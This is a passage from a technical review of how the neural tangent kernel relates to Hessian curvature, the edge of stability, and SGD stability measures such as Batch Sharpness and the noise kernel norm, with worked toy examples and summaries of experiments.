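Each vⱼ is fixed at +1 or −1, and training adjusts only the wⱼ. The second-derivative matrix is diagonal with entries vⱼφ″(wⱼx)x²/√M, so for a smooth φ its largest eigenvalue shrinks like 1/√M as M grows. The squared length of the gradient is an average of M terms and does not shrink. When M is large, the gradient and K therefore change very little within any fixed distance of the starting point.

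Liu and colleagues reject the common explanation that K stays nearly constant in wide networks because the parameters hardly move. Each weight moves by only about 1/√M, but there are M of them, so the total distance does not shrink with width. K can change substantially at any width if the network has a nonlinear activation on its final output or a narrow layer in the middle, and gradient descent can still train such a network successfully.

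### Wide networks at random initialization

Some properties of the eigenvalues follow from the average entries of K. *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2018) studies fully connected networks with independent Gaussian weights and inputs, under squared error, as the width M grows and the number of outputs stays fixed. The proof assumes that the weights in the backward pass are independent of those in the forward pass. Later work showed that this assumption is unnecessary for a wide class of activation functions.

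For a single output in this limit, the diagonal entries of K are all close to some number s, and the off-diagonal entries to some number c. A matrix with exactly these values has one eigenvalue s + (N − 1)c, with eigenvector (1, …, 1), and all its other eigenvalues equal s − c. So if gradients on different inputs have a positive inner product on average, the top eigenvalue is much larger than the rest. The average is positive if the network has biases or an activation such as ReLU, whose average output is not zero.

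With ordinary weights, s, c and the top eigenvalue of F grow in proportion to M, while the average of all P eigenvalues shrinks like 1/M. If the network has m outputs, F has m such large eigenvalues. If ω is the parameter instead, s and c don't depend on the width, and the top eigenvalue of K/N approaches a constant as N grows. The 2019 paper extends the analysis to cross-entropy, where the m large eigenvalues also grow with M but spread out because the predictions differ between examples and classes. *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) proves that, under certain conditions, the largest eigenvalue of K stays bounded when the width instead grows in proportion to the number of examples.

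These results concern G and F. Jacot and colleagues also cover R, and therefore H. They assume a fully connected network with ω as the parameter, a smooth activation and a fixed number of examples, and they let the hidden layers become infinitely wide one after another. In this limit the product GR tends to zero, so G and R act in separate directions, and for every whole number k ≥ 1

tr(Hᵏ) ≈ tr(Gᵏ) + tr(Rᵏ)

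where the trace of a matrix's kth power is the sum of the kth powers of its eigenvalues. For R, this sum vanishes when k ≥ 3 but generally not when k is 1 or 2. That is possible because R has more and more eigenvalues as the width grows, each of them smaller. For example, M eigenvalues of size 1/√M have squares that add up to 1, although the largest tends to zero.

So in this limit, the sharpness equals the top eigenvalue of G even at random initialization, which means the largest eigenvalues of H and G can match without small errors. Under squared error, the sharpness also equals the top eigenvalue of K/N. R still contributes to the sum of the eigenvalues of H and to the sum of their squares, even though K is constant. Jacot and colleagues checked this with two hidden layers of 5,000 units on 256 reduced MNIST images. Over 250 trials, the average traces of the powers of H agreed with the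 theory, and R affected only the traces of H and H².

The result depends on how the outputs scale with width. If the outputs are also divided by √M and the learning rate is multiplied by M, R becomes √M times larger relative to G, and K changes during training. Jacot and colleagues expect that the largest eigenvalue of R does not vanish in this case.

### How K changes at the edge of stability

Under squared error, the top eigenvalue of K/N typically hovers near 2/η at the edge of stability. Its eigenvectors, however, keep changing. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, measured how well K lines up with the vector y of training targets:

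alignment = yᵀKy / (‖y‖² ‖K‖)

Here ‖K‖ is the Frobenius norm, so the alignment is 1 when K is a multiple of yyᵀ. A four-layer GELU network was trained with full-batch gradient descent on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, with targets of ±1. Among runs that started from the same weights and stopped at roughly the same loss, those with larger step sizes reached higher alignment. Larger step sizes also led to higher alignment in a vision transformer, two convolutional networks and a small language model.

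Most of the increase in alignment came while the sharpness was falling. In the GELU network, the alignment rose by an average of 0.003 to 0.0065 per step during those periods, compared with an average change of between −0.0014 and 0.0003 while the sharpness was rising. To test whether falling sharpness causes the alignment, Jiang and colleagues approximated gradient descent at the edge of stability with a smooth process, gradient flow plus a penalty on sharpness. When they removed the penalty partway through training, the alignment was lower.

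They also explain the effect in a two-layer linear network. After a short initial period,

K ≈ c²XᵀX + vvᵀ

where X holds the inputs as columns, c is the size of the second layer's weights, and cv is the vector of outputs. When the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the errors along the top eigenvector of XᵀX grow until they push c² down. Meanwhile ‖v‖² rises, because of a term proportional to η² that gradient flow lacks. Since v points almost along y, the leading eigenvectors of K turn toward the targets. The proof assumes that the first layer's outputs have rank one, that only one eigenvalue becomes unstable and that the loss is no higher after a spike than before it. The team extends the idea to a two-layer ReLU network only in experiments.

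The three-parameter network has the same form, with c = 2 and v = (1, 1). Changing the parameters to a = b₁ = b₂ = √2 leaves both outputs at 2 but changes K from [[5, 1], [1, 5]] to [[4, 2], [2, 4]]. The top eigenvalue stays at 6, but the other falls from 4 to 2, and if the two targets are equal, the alignment rises from 0.83 to 0.95.

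## How the kernel sets the curvature of a mini-batch

Each SGD step uses the loss on one mini-batch, so the curvature of that loss determines how the step behaves. Under squared error, the Gauss-Newton part of the mini-batch Hessian has the same nonzero eigenvalues as a small block of the kernel K. This block explains why small batches have greater curvature than the full training set, and two recent accounts of when SGD becomes unstable use it.

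### The kernel block of a mini-batch

Let B be a mini-batch of b examples, and let J_B be the rows of the Jacobian that belong to them. The Hessian of the mini-batch loss is

H_B = G_B + R_B = (1/b) Σᵢ JᵢᵀAᵢJᵢ + (1/b) Σᵢ Σₖ eᵢₖ ∇²fₖ(xᵢ)

where i runs over the examples in B. Under squared error, G_B = J_BᵀJ_B/b, and by the proof in the previous section its nonzero eigenvalues are those of K_B/b, where K_B = J_BJ_Bᵀ. The matrix K_B is the part of K whose rows and columns belong to the batch, so drawing a different batch just selects different entries of K. Under cross-entropy, the same holds for the block of the output-weighted kernel.

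The divisor is the batch size b, not the training set size N, so in a batch of 10 from a training set of 10,000, each example counts 1,000 times as much toward G_B as it does toward G. With one output and a batch of one example, K_B is a single number, the squared length of the output gradient, which is also the only nonzero eigenvalue of G_B.

For larger batches and a network with one output, let s be the average squared length of the gradients in the batch. The b eigenvalues of K_B/b add up to s, so the largest lies between s/b and s. It equals s/b if the gradients are perpendicular and equally long, and s if they are all parallel.

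### A small R can hide a large R_B

R is the average of R_B over all batches, so residual terms of opposite sign can cancel over the full data but not within a batch. For example, the network ab with a = 2 and b = 1, trained on the same input twice with targets 1 and 3, has R = 0 and a sharpness of 5. With one example per batch, G_B is the same for both batches, but R_B has eigenvalues ±1, and the top eigenvalue of H_B is 5.85 for target 1 and 4.30 for target 3.

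The earlier bound on R also applies to a single batch, so ‖R_B‖ is at most β times the batch's average absolute error (summed over outputs), where β bounds the network's second derivatives. If every example has a small error and β is not too large, R_B is small in every batch. A small average error over all examples does not guarantee this. Suppose one example out of 8,000 has an error of 1 and the rest have none. The average error is 0.000125 over all examples, but 0.125 in a batch of 8 that contains the bad example. Only one batch in a thousand contains it, so a measurement on a few random batches would probably miss it.

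### Why smaller batches have greater curvature

On average, the top eigenvalue of a mini-batch Hessian falls or stays the same as the batch grows, and it is never below the full-batch value. The proof needs only the fact that the top eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix M is the largest value of vᵀMv over unit vectors v. If M is the average of matrices Mᵢ and v is its top eigenvector, then

λ_max(M) = average of vᵀMᵢv ≤ average of λ_max(Mᵢ)

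so the top eigenvalue is a convex function of the matrix. Now take a batch of c examples and all of its subsets of size b < c. The Hessian of the larger batch is the average of the subsets' Hessians, so its top eigenvalue is at most the average of theirs. Averaging over all batches of size c gives

average λ_max(H_B) at size b ≥ average λ_max(H_B) at size c ≥ λ_max(H)

The same argument works for G_B. It applies only to the average over batches, and a particular small batch can have less curvature than the full data, as the batch with the target of 3 does in the ab example.

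In an appendix, Andreyev and Beneventano state the correct inequality for sums of matrices but order the batch sizes backward, with the top eigenvalue rising from b = 1 to b = 256. Their experiments and the rest of their text give the correct order. They also say that equality requires identical matrices, but sharing a top eigenvector is enough. For example, diag(3, 1) and diag(3, 0) both have a top eigenvalue of 3, and so does their average.

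How fast the top eigenvalue falls depends on how similar the examples' gradients are. The table gives the average top eigenvalue of K_B/b for a hypothetical case with four training examples, one output and squared error, where every output gradient has squared length 8.

| Gradients | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 4 (full batch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All perpendicular | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Two perpendicular pairs, identical within each pair | 8 | 5.33 | 4 |
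| All identical | 8 | 8 | 8 |

When the gradients are perpendicular, K_B is 8 times the identity, so the top eigenvalue of K_B/b is 8/b. When they are identical, every entry of K_B is 8, so its top eigenvalue is 8b, and dividing by b gives 8. With two pairs, two of the six possible batches of two contain a whole pair, and for these the top eigenvalue of K_B/b is 8. For the other four it is 4, so the average is 32/6 ≈ 5.33.

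More generally, if examples in the same group have identical gradients and examples in different groups have perpendicular ones, the top eigenvalue is 8 times the share of the batch in its most common group. Small batches are more often split unevenly between groups, which raises their average top eigenvalue. The groups are a crude model of the classes in an image dataset. *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size* (Granziol, Zohren and Roberts, 2020) cites work by Papyan that traces the largest Hessian eigenvalues of classifiers to the average gradients of the classes.

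### How large the difference is in trained networks

The simple kernel from the previous section, with s on the diagonal and c everywhere else, shows what to expect. If c ≥ 0, the top eigenvalue of K_B/b is c + (s − c)/b. It exceeds the full-batch value by

(s − c)(1/b − 1/N)

which is nearly proportional to 1/b while the batch is a small part of the data.

Granziol and colleagues reach a similar result for more general Hessians by treating H_B − H as a random matrix. If the top eigenvalue of H is large enough compared with these random differences, the top eigenvalue of H_B is larger than that of H by an amount proportional to the variance of the Hessian divided by b. The first-order effect of the random differences averages to zero, but the second-order effect is proportional to their variance, which scales as 1/b. They also derive a similar result for the Gauss-Newton matrix, and they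 test the Hessian result on VGG-16, a convolutional network, with CIFAR-100 images.

Andreyev and Beneventano measured the gap between the average top eigenvalue of H_B and the sharpness in two ways. In one, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units on about 8,000 CIFAR-10 images at a batch size of 256, then held the parameters fixed and varied only the batch size b used for the measurement. The gap was roughly proportional to 1/b, as it was at initialization and in a convolutional network at the end of training. For batches above 1,000, the fitted exponent was −1.1 rather than −1. The factor 1/b − 1/N, where N is the number of training images, would produce a deviation in this direction, since its slope on a log-log plot is −1.14 at b = 1,000 when N = 8,192. But the gap there is about 1 and the eigenvalues are about 500, so Andreyev and Beneventano warn that the deviation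 could also be noise in the eigenvalue estimates.

In the other experiment, they trained a separate network at each batch size and measured its gap at the end, using the batch size it had trained with. The single power law disappeared:

| Training batch size | How the gap depends on b |
|---|---|
| Below 10 | Roughly constant |
| 10 to 100 | About b^−0.7 |
| 100 to 1,000 | About b^−1 |

When networks are trained separately at different batch sizes, the batch size affects the parameters as well as the measurement, so K differs between runs. The 1/b law therefore describes a given network, and using it to compare networks trained at different batch sizes can give the wrong answer. Andreyev and Beneventano suggest, but do not test, that networks trained with tiny batches start at or beyond the edge of stability and skip the usual period of rising sharpness.

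### The noise kernel norm

The example with four perpendicular gradients shows why the full-batch rule fails for SGD. The sharpness is 2, so full-batch gradient descent is stable up to a step size of 1. With a batch size of b = 1, a step on one example multiplies its error by 1 − 8η and does not change the other three errors. At η = 0.5 that factor is −3, so training diverges.

Cohen and colleagues left open how to define stability for SGD. They noted that an existing criterion reduces to the 2/η rule when the batch is the whole dataset, but that there was no evidence that SGD on real networks trains right at the criterion's limit.

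Agarwala and Pennington derive a limit for a network that is linear in its parameters, under squared error. With one output per example, an SGD step changes the errors from e to

e − (η/b) K P e

where P keeps the errors of the examples in the batch and sets the rest to zero. Averaged over batches, P is b/N times the identity. The average error therefore follows the full-batch rule and shrinks if every eigenvalue of K/N is below 2/η. But positive and negative errors cancel in an average, so it can shrink while individual runs blow up. Agarwala and Pennington follow the average of the squared errors instead, which cannot cancel.

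Let λⱼ be the eigenvalues of K/N and pⱼ the average squared component of the errors along the jth eigenvector. If the batch is small compared with the dataset and each eigenvector is spread over many examples, one step changes pⱼ to approximately

(1 − ηλⱼ)² pⱼ + (η²λⱼ²/b) Σₖ pₖ

The term on the left is what full-batch training would do. The term on the right comes from the random choice of batch, and it turns error in any direction into error in every other direction with a nonzero eigenvalue. At the boundary of stability the pⱼ stay constant. Solving for pⱼ and adding up over j gives

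(η/b) Σⱼ λⱼ / (2 − ηλⱼ) = 1

The left side approximates what Agarwala and Pennington call the noise kernel norm, which they define exactly as the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the two terms. The norm is 0 for full-batch training and reaches 1 at the boundary if the full-batch part is stable by itself.

Every eigenvalue of K contributes to this sum, so SGD can be unstable even when the sharpness is well below 2/η. If the b largest eigenvalues of K/N are all 1/η, half the full-batch threshold, they already bring the sum to 1. When every ηλⱼ is far below 2, the sum simplifies to

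noise kernel norm ≈ (η/2b) tr(K/N)

The trace of K/N is the average squared gradient length, which is 8 in the four-example problem. At b = 1 the estimate is 4η, so it gives a limit of 0.25. This is exact for perpendicular gradients, because |1 − 8η| < 1 requires η < 0.25. (The sum before simplification gives 0.2, because it assumes many more than four examples.)

The trace depends only on the diagonal of K, so the estimate effectively treats the gradients of the examples in a batch as perpendicular. For four identical gradients and b = 2, it gives a limit of 0.5, but the true limit is 0.25, as in full-batch training. The estimate is wrong here because the single nonzero eigenvalue of K/N is 8, so ηλ is not far below 2.

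Agarwala and Pennington first tested the theory on linear regression with 100 outputs and a batch size of 5. For randomly generated Jacobians, the loss began to diverge where the noise kernel norm reached 1, while the top eigenvalue was still well below 2/η. When they added weight to the diagonal of K, so that some eigenvectors were concentrated on a few examples, training diverged while the norm was well below 1.

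They then computed the norm exactly for a fully connected network trained on 2,500 MNIST images. At b = 1 and intermediate step sizes, the norm rose above 1 and then settled below 1. At larger step sizes, it stayed above 1 for longer and the loss fell slowly. The lowest losses after 480 epochs (passes through the data) came from runs in which the norm ended between about 0.6 and 0.8. The top eigenvalue of the kernel predicted the final loss poorly, even after multiplication by the step size.

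This behavior differs from the full-batch edge of stability, where the sharpness keeps oscillating around its threshold and training still goes well. Here the norm returns from above 1 only once, and training is slow close to 1. Every direction converges slowly near the noise threshold, compared with only one near the full-batch threshold.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the exact calculation would need a matrix with 500,000 rows, so the experiment used the trace estimate with a correction for momentum. The estimate stayed of order 1 while the base step size varied by a factor of 100, and its median was between 0.4 and 0.8 in the runs with the lowest test error. This is weaker evidence than the MNIST result, because the trace estimate is least reliable when some eigenvalues are near 2/η. On ImageNet with cross-entropy, replacing K with the Gauss-Newton trace captured some of the dynamics, but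 with limited quantitative accuracy. The derivation also keeps K fixed, whereas K changes in a real network, and some such change must bring the norm back below 1.

### Batch Sharpness

Andreyev and Beneventano measure curvature along the steps that SGD actually takes. With g_B for the gradient of the mini-batch loss, they define

Batch Sharpness = E[g_BᵀH_B g_B] / E[‖g_B‖²]

where E averages over random batches at the current parameters. If the loss on a batch is quadratic, the step −ηg_B changes that loss by

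−η‖g_B‖² + ½η² g_BᵀH_B g_B

The average of this change is zero exactly when Batch Sharpness equals 2/η. Above 2/η, an SGD step raises, on average, the loss on the mini-batch used to compute it.

Under squared error, g_B = J_Bᵀe_B/b, where e_B holds the batch's errors. Dropping R_B then gives Batch Sharpness in terms of the kernel:

Batch Sharpness ≈ (1/b) E[e_BᵀK_B²e_B] / E[e_BᵀK_B e_B]

Unlike the noise kernel norm, this quantity depends on the current errors. Components of e_B along the leading eigenvectors of K_B count most, because they produce the largest gradients. For the four perpendicular gradients, the quantity is 8/b whatever the errors are, so keeping it below 2/η gives the exact step-size limit of b/4.

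The two perpendicular pairs at b = 2 show how the measures can differ. A batch that contains a whole pair has curvature 8 along its gradient, and any other batch has curvature 4. Whole-pair batches are half as common but have twice the average squared gradient, so both curvatures get equal weight and Batch Sharpness is 6. (This assumes equal targets within each pair, so that the linear model can fit them.)

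| Method | Limit on the step size |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation of the squared errors | 0.375 |
| Noise kernel norm, exact definition | 0.375 |
| Noise kernel norm, trace estimate | 0.5 |
| Batch Sharpness below 2/η | 0.333 |

Between 0.333 and 0.375, Batch Sharpness is above 2/η but SGD converges. This conflicts with the paper's theorem that the average squared mini-batch gradient grows exponentially whenever Batch Sharpness exceeds 2/η + cη, for some absolute constant c, even if the sharpness is below 2/η.

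A case with one parameter shows that no such constant exists. Suppose that two examples have quadratic losses with a common minimum at zero and curvatures of 100 and 300. At b = 1, Batch Sharpness is 280, which exceeds the 2/η of about 267 for a step size of 0.0075. Each step multiplies the parameter by 0.25 or −1.25 with equal probability, so its mean square and the average squared gradient both shrink by 19% per step. Multiplying both curvatures by the same factor and dividing the step size by it leaves this shrinkage unchanged. As the factor grows, the excess of Batch Sharpness over 2/η grows without limit, while cη goes to zero. Batch Sharpness above 2/η therefore does not by itself prove that SGD diverges, because a step can raise the loss of its own batch and the next step, on a different batch, can lower it by more.

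The evidence for Batch Sharpness is therefore experimental. Andreyev and Beneventano trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNets without batch normalization on subsets of CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), using squared error and constant step sizes. Batch Sharpness rose early in training and then hovered around 2/η, regardless of batch size. They call this regime the edge of stochastic stability. The sharpness settled below 2/η, and was lower for smaller batches. The average top eigenvalue of H_B settled between 2/η and 4/η, at a level that varied with the batch size. This eigenvalue overstates the relevant curvature because the steps do not point along the top eigenvector.

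A plateau at 2/η is weak evidence by itself, because another ratio reaches 2/η whenever SGD jitters around a minimum:

E[g_BᵀH g_B] / ‖∇L‖²

This ratio uses the full Hessian H and divides by the full-batch gradient. In one of the paper's examples, there is a single parameter x and two data points, whose losses have minima at x = +1 and x = −1 and curvature 1. With one point per batch and step size η, x keeps fluctuating with variance η/(2 − η). The average numerator divided by the average denominator is then exactly 2/η for every step size below 2. Batch Sharpness is always 1, which correctly gives 2 as the largest stable step size.

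To distinguish a real stability limit from such jitter, Andreyev and Beneventano changed the step size or batch size partway through training. Once Batch Sharpness had reached 2/η, increasing the step size or shrinking the batch made the loss spike, after which Batch Sharpness settled at the threshold for the new step size. The sharpness was below 2/η both before and after the change, so it could not explain the spike. When they doubled the step size earlier, while the jitter ratio was already at 2/η but Batch Sharpness was still below the new threshold, the loss did not spike. Cutting the step size or enlarging the batch restarted progressive sharpening.

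These interventions are good evidence that Batch Sharpness tracks a real limit in the networks tested. Those networks are all image classifiers, though, and the paper has no complete theory of why the plateau should be at 2/η. Batch Sharpness is also computed from H_B, so its plateau is not direct evidence about K. The kernel formula has the same plateau only if R_B contributes little along the mini-batch gradients.

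### Momentum raises or lowers the limit

Most training adds momentum, which replaces the gradient in each update with a running sum v ← μv + g_B, where μ is typically 0.9. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues, 2026) found that momentum raises the plateau of Batch Sharpness to 2(1 + μ)/η with large batches and lowers it to 2(1 − μ)/η with small ones. For μ = 0.9 and η = 0.005, the two levels are 760 and 40, compared with 400 for plain SGD. In the paper's experiments on about 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, small batches had 16 or fewer images, and a broad transition between the two regimes covers many of the batch sizes commonly used on CIFAR-10.

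The two factors come from how gradients add up in the running sum v. At the full-batch threshold, the gradient flips sign at every step, so successive terms partly cancel and v settles at g/(1 + μ). With small batches, SGD may not see a given example again for a long time. Until it does, the example's gradient stays in the running sum and contributes g(1 + μ + μ² + …) = g/(1 − μ) in total. The effective step size is then η/(1 − μ), or ten times η when μ = 0.9. Andreyev and colleagues obtain the same effective step size from an analysis of mean-square stability, and the momentum correction to Agarwala and Pennington's trace estimate is the same factor.

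Plain SGD with step size η/(1 − μ) ended at about the same sharpness as small-batch SGD with momentum, but the two runs followed different paths. Increasing μ, increasing η or shrinking the batch triggered loss spikes in the small-batch regime, as in the earlier experiments. Andreyev and colleagues still call Batch Sharpness an indicator of instability, not a certificate of it, when SGD uses momentum.

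The 2026 paper also changes the definition. It computes the ratio g_BᵀH_B g_B/‖g_B‖² for each batch and then averages the ratios, so large gradients no longer get more weight. For the two perpendicular pairs at b = 2, this gives 5.33 instead of 6. The link to the average change in a batch's own loss holds only for the original definition, and plateau levels from the two papers are not strictly comparable.

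### How far SGD lowers the full-batch sharpness

If SGD holds the curvature of its mini-batches near 2/η, the kernel block can explain why the sharpness settles lower. With four perpendicular gradients and b = 1, a batch has four times the curvature of the full data, so the sharpness can reach only a quarter of 2/η. If the four gradients are identical, the batch and the full data have the same curvature, and the sharpness can reach 2/η. But SGD also changes the gradients during training, so we can't use this comparison at fixed parameters to predict a run's final sharpness.

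Agarwala and Pennington studied conservative sharpening, their term for the way SGD slows the rise in sharpness. In a model whose outputs are quadratic in the parameters, with random errors and second derivatives, smaller batches made the largest eigenvalue of K grow faster at first but level off sooner. The slowdown was stronger for larger eigenvalues, which could keep a network below the full-batch threshold while the trace of K, and with it the noise kernel norm, continues to rise. The calculation covers only the first steps after a random start.

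Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, offer a formula for the final level. They build on an explanation of the full-batch case in which oscillation along the top eigenvector pushes the sharpness down. Let x be the displacement along that eigenvector. Ordinary training raises the sharpness at a rate proportional to α, and the oscillation lowers it at a rate proportional to γx²/2, where γ is the squared length of the sharpness's gradient after removing its component along the top eigenvector. The two effects balance when the average of x² is 2α/γ.

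In full-batch training, x can keep oscillating only if the sharpness is about 2/η. In SGD, gradient noise also keeps x moving. If the sharpness is 2/η + y and the noise along the top eigenvector has variance σ², one step gives

average x² → (1 + ηy)² × average x² + η²σ²

For the average to stay at 2α/γ, y has to be negative. To first order in ηy,

2/η − sharpness ≈ ηγσ² / (4α)

Since σ² is proportional to 1/b for small batches, so is the gap, as long as α and γ do not change much.

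Liao and colleagues tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, for which 2/η is 200. A fully connected network reached a sharpness of 207.8 with the full batch, 207.4 at b = 1,000 and 190.8 at b = 50. A convolutional network reached about 202 with the full batch and 131 at b = 50. The fitted exponent for the fully connected network was −1.27, while the predicted exponent was −1. Sampling without replacement explains only part of the difference, since it would make the exponent about −1.07 over this range of batch sizes.

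The derivation assumes a well-separated top eigenvalue, limited noise, and values of α, γ and σ² that stay constant while the sharpness is at its plateau. The absolute size of the predicted gap is sensitive to how α is measured, so the experiments mainly support the prediction of how the gap varies with b. Even this prediction is not universal, since Andreyev and Beneventano tested a wider range of batch sizes and found no power law in 2/η minus the sharpness. The level at which the sharpness settled also depended on the scale of the initial weights, the architecture and the amount of data. This is compatible with the formula, because α, γ and σ² can all depend on the path training has taken, but it means that the step size and batch size alone do not determine the final sharpness.

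The two papers also disagree about the role of noise. In Liao and colleagues' formula, gradient noise is enough to lower the sharpness, even if every mini-batch has the same Hessian. Andreyev and Beneventano argue that the mini-batch Hessians must differ. When they added Gaussian noise to full-batch gradient descent, either equally in all directions or with a separate variance for each parameter, the sharpness still rose to about 2/η. It settled lower only when they generated the noise by randomly reweighting the examples, which also varies the Hessian. But noise spread over millions of parameters probably has very little variance along the top eigenvector, in which case the formula would also predict a sharpness close to 2/η. A decisive experiment would add noise that matches mini-batch noise along that eigenvector, without varying the Hessian between batches.

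## Measured overlaps in image classification

H = G + R in every network, but only measurements can establish how much R matters in a trained one. Five groups have published relevant results for image classifiers, and each compared something different:

| Study | Matrices | Property | Point in training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreyev and Beneventano | H, K and JᵀJ on mini-batches | Largest eigenvalue | Edge of stochastic stability | Squared error in the main experiments |
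| Thomas and colleagues | H, F and C | Trace and cosine | The start, then every 75,000 steps | Cross-entropy |
| Cohen and colleagues | H and G | Largest eigenvalue | Throughout | Cross-entropy |
| Li and colleagues | H and C | Leading eigenvalues and the subspace of their eigenvectors | Throughout | Cross-entropy |
| Bauer and colleagues | F only | Whole spectrum | After reaching 100% training accuracy | Cross-entropy |

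### The largest eigenvalue on a mini-batch

Andreyev and Beneventano compare the Hessian with the kernel directly in a very short appendix. For a range of batch sizes, they plot the mini-batch top eigenvalue (the largest eigenvalue of H_B, averaged over batches) with the largest eigenvalues of the mini-batch kernel and of J_BᵀJ_B/b. The networks were at the edge of stochastic stability, where Batch Sharpness hovers near 2/η. They report that the three quantities generally overlap. The comparison covers only the largest eigenvalues, although the appendix's title mentions an overlap between the Hessian and the Fisher matrix.

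K_B/b and J_BᵀJ_B/b have the same nonzero eigenvalues in any network, so their top eigenvalues must be equal. Empirically, the top eigenvalue of H_B is also close to theirs.

Andreyev and Beneventano call the kernel "averaged", which is ambiguous. Averaging J_BᵀJ_B/b over all batches before computing the eigenvalue would give JᵀJ/N, whatever the batch size. For small batches, the top eigenvalue of JᵀJ/N can be far too low. In the earlier case of four perpendicular gradients, it is 2, while every batch of one example has a top eigenvalue of 8.

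Averaging the kernel blocks entry by entry can also make the top eigenvalue too low. Suppose the four gradients are g, g, −g and −g, each with squared length 8. After division by the batch size, the block for every batch of two has a top eigenvalue of 8, but the average of these blocks has a top eigenvalue of only 5.33. The sensible procedure is to divide each K_B by b, compute its top eigenvalue and average the results over batches, which matches how the paper defines the mini-batch top eigenvalue of the Hessian.

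In the paper's other experiments, the mini-batch top eigenvalue of H settles close to 2/η for very small batches. It settles at higher values as the batch size increases, up to a critical batch size, beyond which it falls. Above the critical batch size, the sharpness also comes close to 2/η, and training resembles full-batch gradient descent.

### What the plot leaves unspecified

Andreyev and Beneventano don't name the network, the dataset or the loss in either the appendix or the caption. The plot probably comes from one of the paper's usual setups, which train a fully connected network, a five-layer convolutional network or a small ResNet with squared error on about 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. The plot appears in the fourth version of the paper, from July 2025. They posted a fifth version in December 2025.

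The scale of the squared error is also unclear. The paper includes the factor of one half in a one-dimensional example and, implicitly, in a toy network whose Hessian eigenvalue it gives as a² + b². Its appendix on quadratic losses omits the factor, as an earlier section explained. The paper also doesn't specify whether the loss sums or averages over the ten outputs.

The experiments ran in PyTorch, and the baseline network has a step size of 0.004, so 2/η is 500. The mini-batch top eigenvalue of H settles between 500 and 1,000. If the training loss was PyTorch's default squared error and R_B was small, the top eigenvalue of J_BᵀJ_B/b would be five times larger, between 2,500 and 5,000. The overlap therefore suggests that the loss was half the sum of squares, or that the plotted kernel includes a correction for this factor.

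Andreyev and Beneventano add that J_BᵀJ_B/b corresponds to the Fisher matrix "in vision classification tasks". This is true when the loss is half the squared error, but under cross-entropy the Fisher matrix also contains the output curvature A.

### An exact overlap and a misleading average

The toy network computes f(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂ and has two training examples, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and targets 1 and −1. Suppose training ends at a₁ = 2, b₁ = ½, a₂ = 1 and b₂ = −1. These weights fit both targets, so R_B is zero for every batch. With one example per batch, the top eigenvalue is 2² + (½)² = 4.25 for the first example and 2 for the second, which average to 3.125. With both examples in the batch, it is 2.125. H_B and K_B/b have the same top eigenvalues in each case.

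The paper writes b₁ and b₂ as the diagonal of a 2 × 2 matrix. The paper's eigenvalue formula is correct only if training cannot change the off-diagonal entries. If training can change them, the gradient on the first example has another component, a₂, and the eigenvalue becomes a₁² + a₂² + b₁².

When a network does not fit its targets, averaging over batches can make the top eigenvalues of H_B and G_B appear to agree more closely than they do. In the network ab, the top eigenvalue of G_B is 5 for targets of both 1 and 3. The top eigenvalue of H_B is 5.85 for the target of 1, which is 17% higher, and 4.30 for the target of 3, which is 14% lower. These two values average 5.08, within 2% of 5. Plotting the ratio of H_B's top eigenvalue to G_B's for each batch would reveal the differences.

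### Comparing whole matrices in small networks

Thomas and colleagues computed H, F and C exactly, which required very small networks. They converted images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN to greyscale and shrank them to 7 × 7 pixels. They tested five architectures:

- logistic regression
- fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers
- three-layer convolutional networks with and without batch normalization, which rescales hidden activations using batch statistics

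The network with one hidden layer has 49 inputs, 70 ReLU units and ten outputs, for a total of about 4,200 parameters, so each matrix has about 18 million entries. The baseline network of Andreyev and Beneventano has about two million parameters, so each matrix would have about four trillion.

Thomas and colleagues trained their networks using SGD with a momentum of 0.9, at three step sizes, two batch sizes (64 and 512) and five training set sizes between 5,000 and 50,000 images. The networks were small but could still memorize data. In a separate experiment on 2,000 SVHN images, networks with one hidden layer of more than 20 units fit the training set completely.

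They used two measures to compare matrices M₁ and M₂:

scale = tr(M₁) / tr(M₂)

cosine = tr(M₁M₂) / (‖M₁‖ ‖M₂‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The cosine is 1 if one matrix is a positive multiple of the other, and if the scale is also 1, the two matrices are equal.

At the start of training, H was not aligned with F or C, but all three pairs of matrices quickly reached a very high cosine similarity. The traces of H and F were very close, while the trace of C was larger than both.

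"Quickly" is relative to the time between measurements. A run of 75,000 steps makes 96 passes through 50,000 images at batch size 64, and 7,680 passes through 5,000 images at batch size 512. Most image classifiers finish training within a few hundred passes. The results therefore show that H and F were misaligned at the start and aligned late in training, but not when they became aligned.

### Why the traces of H and F had to match

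Most of the architectures guarantee that the traces of H and F match closely, so the measured match is much weaker evidence than it seems. Logistic regression is linear in its parameters, so H and F are identical at every step. In the fully connected ReLU networks, R has zeros on its diagonal, so the traces of H and F are equal for any weights.

The same is true of the convolutional network without batch normalization, if it also uses ReLU. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions, but the network's output is still piecewise linear in the weights of any one layer. Only batch normalization can make the traces differ, and only when it computes its statistics from the current batch, because with fixed statistics it is a linear operation on the activations.

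The cosine is more informative, because R does affect it. If R is perpendicular to F in the sense that tr(FR) = 0, then

cosine of H and F = 1 / √(1 + ‖R‖²/‖F‖²)

This falls slowly as R grows. When ‖R‖ is 10% of ‖F‖, the cosine is 0.995, and at 50% it is still 0.89.

Large eigenvalues also dominate the cosine. Suppose F has one eigenvalue of 100 and the rest are zero. Let H have the same top eigenvalue and eigenvector, plus 500 eigenvalues of 0.1 and 500 of −0.1. The scale is exactly 1 and the cosine is 0.9995, even though H has curvature in 1,000 directions where F has none.

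Thomas and colleagues note that the measured cosines were much higher than those between two random low-rank matrices, but that baseline is very low. Two random projections onto ten-dimensional subspaces of a 4,200-dimensional space have an average cosine of 10/4,200, or about 0.002.

### Why C was larger than F

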